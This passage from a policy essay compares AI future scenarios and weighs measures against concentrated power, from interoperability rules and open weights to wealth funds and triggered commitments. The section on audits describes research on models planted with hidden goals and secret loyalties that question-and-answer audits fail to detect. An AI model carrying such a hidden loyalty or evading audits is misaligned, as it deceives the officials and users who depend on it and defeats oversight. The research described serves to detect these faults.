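In the fast scenarios, power tends to end up with a government, a handful of licensed companies or AI itself. The exception is the Wild Frontier, which requires advanced AI to be cheap. Power is also concentrated in some of the slow scenarios, but usually in companies whose customers might still find another supplier.

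Ambitious agreements appear in the scenarios only where AI is improving quickly, usually after an accident or a military crisis has frightened governments. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds follow the same pattern.

### What the writers assumed

Some of these patterns come from how the scenarios were selected. CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule, which removed 128 combinations, excluded an escalating contest between the United States and China without AI that greatly speeds up AI research. This rule is why CFG's slow scenarios have no arms race. British officials, by contrast, included a scenario, Open Frontier, in which progress is slow, the world has split into American and Chinese blocs, and there is conflict in East Asia.

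CFG also left out the scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. Its scenarios therefore can't show how often powerful open models would lead to disaster.

The British officials give reasons for more of the links they draw between progress and control, and they include objections. They suggest that rapid progress concentrates control because it needs huge amounts of data and compute, and that slower progress may let open-weight developers catch up. But they note that open models had been catching up even while progress was rapid. They also say more capable AI could either drive an arms race or persuade states to cooperate, which is why scenarios with similar AI can score either 5 or 1 for cooperation.

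The studies share advisers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, advised CFG. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD's four classes of progress, also advised CFG, and Hobbs advised the UK government as well. Neither CFG nor the UK government gives probabilities, so the share of scenarios that end in concentrated power is not a forecast of how likely that outcome is.

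### Where events have overtaken them

In the British slow trajectory, AI can complete software tasks by 2030 that would take an expert days. The best models already complete tasks that take about a working week. The lowest capability score also describes AI that can't produce scientific breakthroughs on its own, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that description out of date. In the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that take a month, about four times the present length. If the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach that point in roughly seven months. The middle trajectory also requires AI to do most of a remote worker's job, which may take longer.

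In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. In Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, whereas most measured lags in 2026 were between four and seven months. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI can make it at least three times as fast. METR's central estimate is that AI makes research at Anthropic about twice as fast, so the current situation falls between CFG's two categories, automated and not automated.

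A more serious problem is that the compute limits in three of CFG's five scenarios are probably too high to work. Governments restrict open models trained with more than 10^26 operations in Plateau and Big AI, and more than 10^27 in Diplomacy. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below both limits. A ban at either level would still have let developers publish models of that quality, so it probably wouldn't have protected the closed companies' market or stopped dangerous models from spreading.

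Augmented Growth, Diplomacy and The Corked Bottle all rely on an alarming incident to make governments cooperate. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an incident, and it was followed within five months by short pauses, a voluntary accord and a British proposal for a compact. In CFG's story, countries agree to fund safety research together within months of a theft of only $140,000, and the United States and China accept limits on releases about a year later. Governments still have time to match that schedule, but the first real incident hasn't produced a binding agreement.

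## Measures against concentrated power when the trajectory is unknown

Governments have to choose protective measures before they know whether AI will stall, and a measure against one danger can make another worse. Boaz Barak (2026) describes this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* as a tension between control and distribution. The danger that terrorists will use AI to make weapons is a reason for control, such as restrictions on open-weight models and on who may use frontier models. The danger of concentrated power is a reason for wider access and for more openness about what companies and governments do with AI.

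One of Barak's scenarios shows how restricting access to AI can go wrong. Terrorists carry out a serious attack with AI's help, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. Only the companies' own researchers and national security agencies can then use the best AI. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The restrictions respond to a real attack, but they give a few people sole access to the best AI and make it hard for each government to know what the other has.

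How widely AI should be available depends largely on whether access helps defenders more than attackers. Barak thinks it does in computer security, because a hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI install its updates and watch its network. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he would restrict what models answer, mainly to gain time for other defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Barak works at OpenAI, which earns money from wide access, but his distinction is still useful. Where general release is too dangerous, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no single group has the best AI to itself.

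### Competition and interoperability rules

When rival assistants are about equally good, most people use the one that came with their phone. Interoperability rules require the phone's software to work as well with competitors' assistants as with the built-in one. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) sets out two binding decisions of 16 July under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. Google must let Android users call up a rival assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in their apps, such as booking a taxi. It must also share anonymised search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web.

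Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses safeguards and risks a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The Commission partly gave way. Five features are now open only to assistants that pass a certification scheme run by Google, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). This may protect users, but it also lets Google decide which competitors get access.

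These rules should help most after a stall, when companies can no longer win customers just by having a better model. They do less while progress continues, because they can't give anyone access to a model that the leader keeps to itself. They are also slow to take effect. The Android changes start in July 2027, a year after the decision, and at the recent pace AI will by then complete tasks ten times as long. But regulators spent over a decade trying to loosen Google's hold on search, with little success, which is a reason to set rules for assistants before people form habits.

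Beyond phones, the European Commission has opened three investigations into cloud computing, where ownership is more concentrated than in AI models. The Commission has admitted that the Act can't deal with "every competition issue in the AI value chain", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Ordinary merger control would matter a great deal in a financial crash, when the richest companies could buy their bankrupt rivals' data centres.

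### Public compute and open-weight models

A publicly owned computing cluster would let universities, start-ups and auditors run AI without renting chips from a company they compete with or are investigating. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, also set up a consortium to plan such a cluster, called CalCompute.

A government is unlikely to keep up with the frontier by building its own computing cluster. Anthropic recently spent almost $10 billion on computing in one quarter, so $1 billion of public money would cover about nine days of that spending. A government could still use a $1 billion cluster to test other developers' models. After a stall, it could also run open-weight models close to the best available, which would give customers an alternative if private suppliers failed. But the chips would lose most of their value within a few years, and the officials deciding who gets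 the compute could favour their friends.

Open-weight release needs no public money. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't raise the price or cut them off. After a stall, this could give nearly everyone a model as good as the leader's. While progress continues, it guarantees only that the public has a model a few months behind the best. The main drawback is that nobody can recall a dangerous model, and people can remove its safeguards.

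Delayed release is a possible compromise. Suppose developers had to wait a year before publishing a model's weights, which would give defenders a year to prepare. In a long stall, the delay would run out and everyone would have the best model. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the newest published model would always have a tenth of the effective compute of the best model.

Governments cannot rely on companies to keep publishing open models, because companies do so for business reasons that may change. In Barak's scenario, China gives up open models as soon as its contest with the United States becomes secret.

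### Limits on what governments may do with AI

Laws that restrain governments were written for states that act through people. Barak worries about AI tax inspectors, which would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government used them against its opponents. He doesn't want AI to act as the whistleblower instead, partly because a model in a secret facility would have too little information about the outside world to determine whether its orders are part of a plot. He would rather limit what officials may order and give strong AI to the people who oversee those officials.

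In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests several such limits. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee fully autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges controlling an off switch, and nobody could use these weapons inside the country. The government could no longer get around privacy law by buying Americans' personal data in bulk from companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

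In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved limits on military AI in its draft defence bill for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and shut it off, the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets, and AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the draft also tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The limits weren't yet law in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill.

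The draft is weak on surveillance, which would matter most after a stall because existing AI can already watch a population and would keep getting cheaper. The rules on weapons matter more if progress continues. Either way, the usual objection is that a country that restrains itself will lose to one that doesn't. That objection is serious for weapons used abroad but weak for domestic use, because a ban on turning autonomous weapons against citizens leaves the country's defences intact. Ensuring that a government obeys is harder than answering this objection. Barak notes that the US Congress and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may struggle to check decisions made at AI speed.

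### Audits for hidden loyalties

Limits on officials won't help if the AI they use is secretly loyal to someone else. The possible damage grows as officials depend more on AI, and over 60% of US federal employees now use it daily, according to IAPS's *AI Integrity*.

Auditors can look for such loyalties, but they need far more access than a customer has. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded had the model's parameters and training data. The team that could only ask the model questions failed, and most outside auditors have only that access. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have simple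 secret loyalties that question-and-answer audits don't detect.

To improve auditing methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often an auditing method finds it. A method that does well on these models might still miss a loyalty hidden by a more skilful developer.

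It also matters who employs the auditors. Dillingham and two colleagues point out that every US body now able to check frontier models for secret loyalties belongs to the executive branch. That branch has good reason to look for loyalty to China or an AI company, but much less to look for loyalty to its own officials. It also has power over the companies through chip export licences, antitrust cases and Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company hoping for a contract might even bias its model without being asked. The three propose a technical team that answers to Congress, and want independent researchers to start auditing commercial models in the meantime.

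Current US policy on buying AI relies less on outside evaluators. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo meant to keep biased AI out of government. The memo lets vendors evaluate their own products (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*), and a vendor that had hidden a loyalty in its AI would be unlikely to report it.

Audits are useful whether AI progress stalls or continues, but they are easier after a stall, when there are fewer new models to check and auditors can catch up with the developers' tools. While progress continues, auditors have to check each model before developers use it to help build the next one, so audits of released products come too late. The main drawback is weaker security, since every auditor with a copy of the parameters is another target for thieves.

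### A public share of AI wealth

If income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, governments can tax the owners or make more people owners. Anthropic (2026) discusses both in a policy framework published in June. The US government has begun to open investment accounts for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them to all working-age adults, starting with young people and those in jobs exposed to AI. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies.

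Such accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after eighteen. Anthropic accepts that they wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term. It lists higher capital gains taxes, levies on AI use and public wealth funds as possible responses to large losses, but doesn't yet endorse any. The company would have to pay some of these taxes, which may help explain its caution.

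The right tax depends on the trajectory. If AI prices fall fourfold a year after a stall while usage doubles, receipts from a percentage tax on AI companies' revenue would halve each year. Receipts from a fixed levy per token would double, but a levy that started at 5% of the price would reach 80% after two years. Shares in AI companies would also do poorly, because competition would pass most of the gains on to customers. A fund that owned a bit of every company, including those that use AI, would do reasonably well either way. In an earlier collection of proposals, Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI revenue among the ideas for fast-moving scenarios, in which the owners' profits would be largest.

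Ownership also spreads income more than power. An account holder with a few hundred dollars of AI shares has no real say over what the company does. A large public fund would have a say, but the politicians running it would exercise that say, and they would also profit from regulating the companies lightly. Individual accounts avoid this problem. Neither would be safe under a government that no longer needed its citizens, because it could stop paying them.

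### Guaranteed access for other countries

Countries without frontier developers depend on a few American and Chinese companies, and on the governments that can order those companies to stop serving them. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment freely, defend one another and spread AI's benefits among themselves. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries outside the coalition would get none of the equipment, to give them a reason to join. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that more governments can run AI.

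A data centre on home soil protects a country well if AI progress stalls. Its owners could keep running an open-weight model even if the Americans withdrew. If progress continues, they also need each new model, so a guarantee of access would have to cover future models and perhaps military versions. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a country that goes three years without updates would fall a thousandfold behind. Amodei compares a three-year gap to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

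Allies could ask for such a guarantee now, while the United States still needs their chip factories and diplomatic support. The guarantee would be worth much less if they waited until the United States needed neither. The drawbacks are that spies would have more places to steal a model from and, in Amodei's version, the coalition would be more sharply divided from everyone else. The coalition is so far only a proposal. The two American bills he cites as a first step, MATCH and OVERWATCH, are export controls that would deny chips to adversaries but would not guarantee allies anything.

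### When to act before the trajectory is clear

A government can decide whether to act now or wait for better evidence by comparing the expected loss from each. Suppose acting now causes a loss of c. AI progress continues with probability q, and if it does, failing to prevent concentrated power causes a loss of V. Waiting lowers the chance of preventing that loss by d, so the expected loss from waiting is q × d × V. The government should act now if this is greater than c.

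With c at 1, V at 100 and d at 0.3, waiting loses 30 if progress continues. Acting early is worthwhile whenever q is above one in thirty, or about 3%, so even someone 95% sure of a stall should act. These numbers are only illustrative, and with a large enough V almost any measure would seem worthwhile, including bad ones. It is therefore important to count the harm a measure might do as carefully as the harm it might prevent.

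A measure that itself concentrates power has a higher c. Suppose a licensing law gives officials so much control over AI that it adds two percentage points to the chance of an equally large loss. That raises c by 2, so q now has to exceed 10%. If the law adds 20 points, q has to exceed 70%. Centralised AI projects could easily add that much.

Early laws may also address the wrong dangers. Amodei says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for its own future models, those that turned out to matter very little could easily take up 95% of the effort. If an early law has only a one in five chance of addressing the real danger, d falls from 0.3 to 0.06 and the threshold for q rises to about 17%. Because of this risk, Anthropic first supported laws that only require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, as California, New York and Illinois now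 do. Such laws impose little burden and provide evidence for better ones. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to require testing and to give the government power to block unsafe models.

If a measure also brings a benefit of 5 after a stall, and everything else is as in the first example, it is worth its cost of 1 at any value of q. Independent audits and limits on surveillance would probably help after a stall too. The value of measures that help only if progress continues depends heavily on d. RAND's simulations, in which countermeasures against self-improving AI quickly lost their effect when delayed, suggest that d could be large.

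### Commitments triggered by agreed observations

Governments can also decide now how they will respond to certain events later. Anthropic's framework works this way, with the US unemployment rate as the main trigger. At around 5%, the government would expand investment accounts and training. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and could regulate how fast companies replace workers. Above historical peaks, it would replace lost income for a large share of the workforce and look for new taxes to pay for it. Agreeing in advance is easier because nobody yet knows who will lose their job or which companies will pay.

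The United States already has a trigger that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that this trigger can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has also repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Unemployment is also an ambiguous signal. It reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could stay low while wages collapsed, so Anthropic would also watch wages and labour's share of national income. Even these might give little warning, since wages in Korinek and Suh's example stay high until shortly before they collapse.

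Commitments about power need other triggers:

- If AI research at any company runs at three times its earlier pace, outside evaluators get permanent access to its unreleased models.
- If a few AI companies come to pay a large share of a government's revenue, a law passed beforehand sends part of the money directly to citizens.
- If AI funding collapses, regulators must approve every sale of a large data centre to one of the biggest owners.

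The trigger in the last example could help prepare for a stall, but it could also be set off when there isn't one. AI funding fell by more than half between the first and third quarters of 2026 while models kept improving. That false alarm would have done little harm, since the rule only adds a review. A trigger for a drastic measure needs several consistent signals.

The greatest weakness of such triggers is that the decisive progress may not be public. If a company keeps its best model secret for six months, a trigger based on released models fires six months late. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company's AI will by then be at about three times the agreed level. In Barak's scenario, outsiders learn what the secret models can do only when one of them misbehaves in public. By the time a trigger fires, the people it was meant to restrain may also be powerful enough to ignore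 it.

Evaluators inside the companies and the whistleblower protections that 80,000 Hours recommends would make secrecy harder. A government could also reverse the burden of proof. The commitment would take effect on a set date unless the company showed, with evidence that outsiders could check, that its best internal model was still below the threshold. A company that refused to open its records would be bound. This would burden companies more if AI stalls, because they would have to keep proving that their models were below the threshold, but it is the only version that doesn't depend on outsiders noticing a secret breakthrough in time.

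### The measures by trajectory

| Measure | After a stall | If progress continues | Main cost | Tried in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and interoperability rules | Strong help, especially against mergers in a crash | Some help, but slow and limited to released models | Security risks | EU decisions on Android and search data |
| Public compute | Some help as an alternative supplier | Little help beyond testing and research | Officials decide who gets it | Plans for CalCompute in California |
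| Open-weight release | Strong help | Some help, with the public months behind | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Voluntary releases by companies |
| Limits on state use of AI | Strong help against surveillance | Strong help if in force before AI replaces soldiers and officials | Possible military disadvantage | Draft US defence bill |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Strong help, with time to catch up | Strong help only with access to unreleased models | More places to steal a model from | Research such as AuditBench, no independent US government auditor |
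| Public share of AI wealth | Modest help, better from a broad fund than from AI shares | Strong help with income, little with control | Politicians may control the fund | US accounts for newborns |
| Guaranteed access for other countries | Strong help if they have their own data centres | Strong help only if it covers future models | Theft, and sharper division into blocs | Proposals only |
| Triggered commitments | Some help, if a trigger covers a crash | Strong help only if outsiders can see internal progress | False alarms and constant reporting | Existing trigger for US unemployment benefits |
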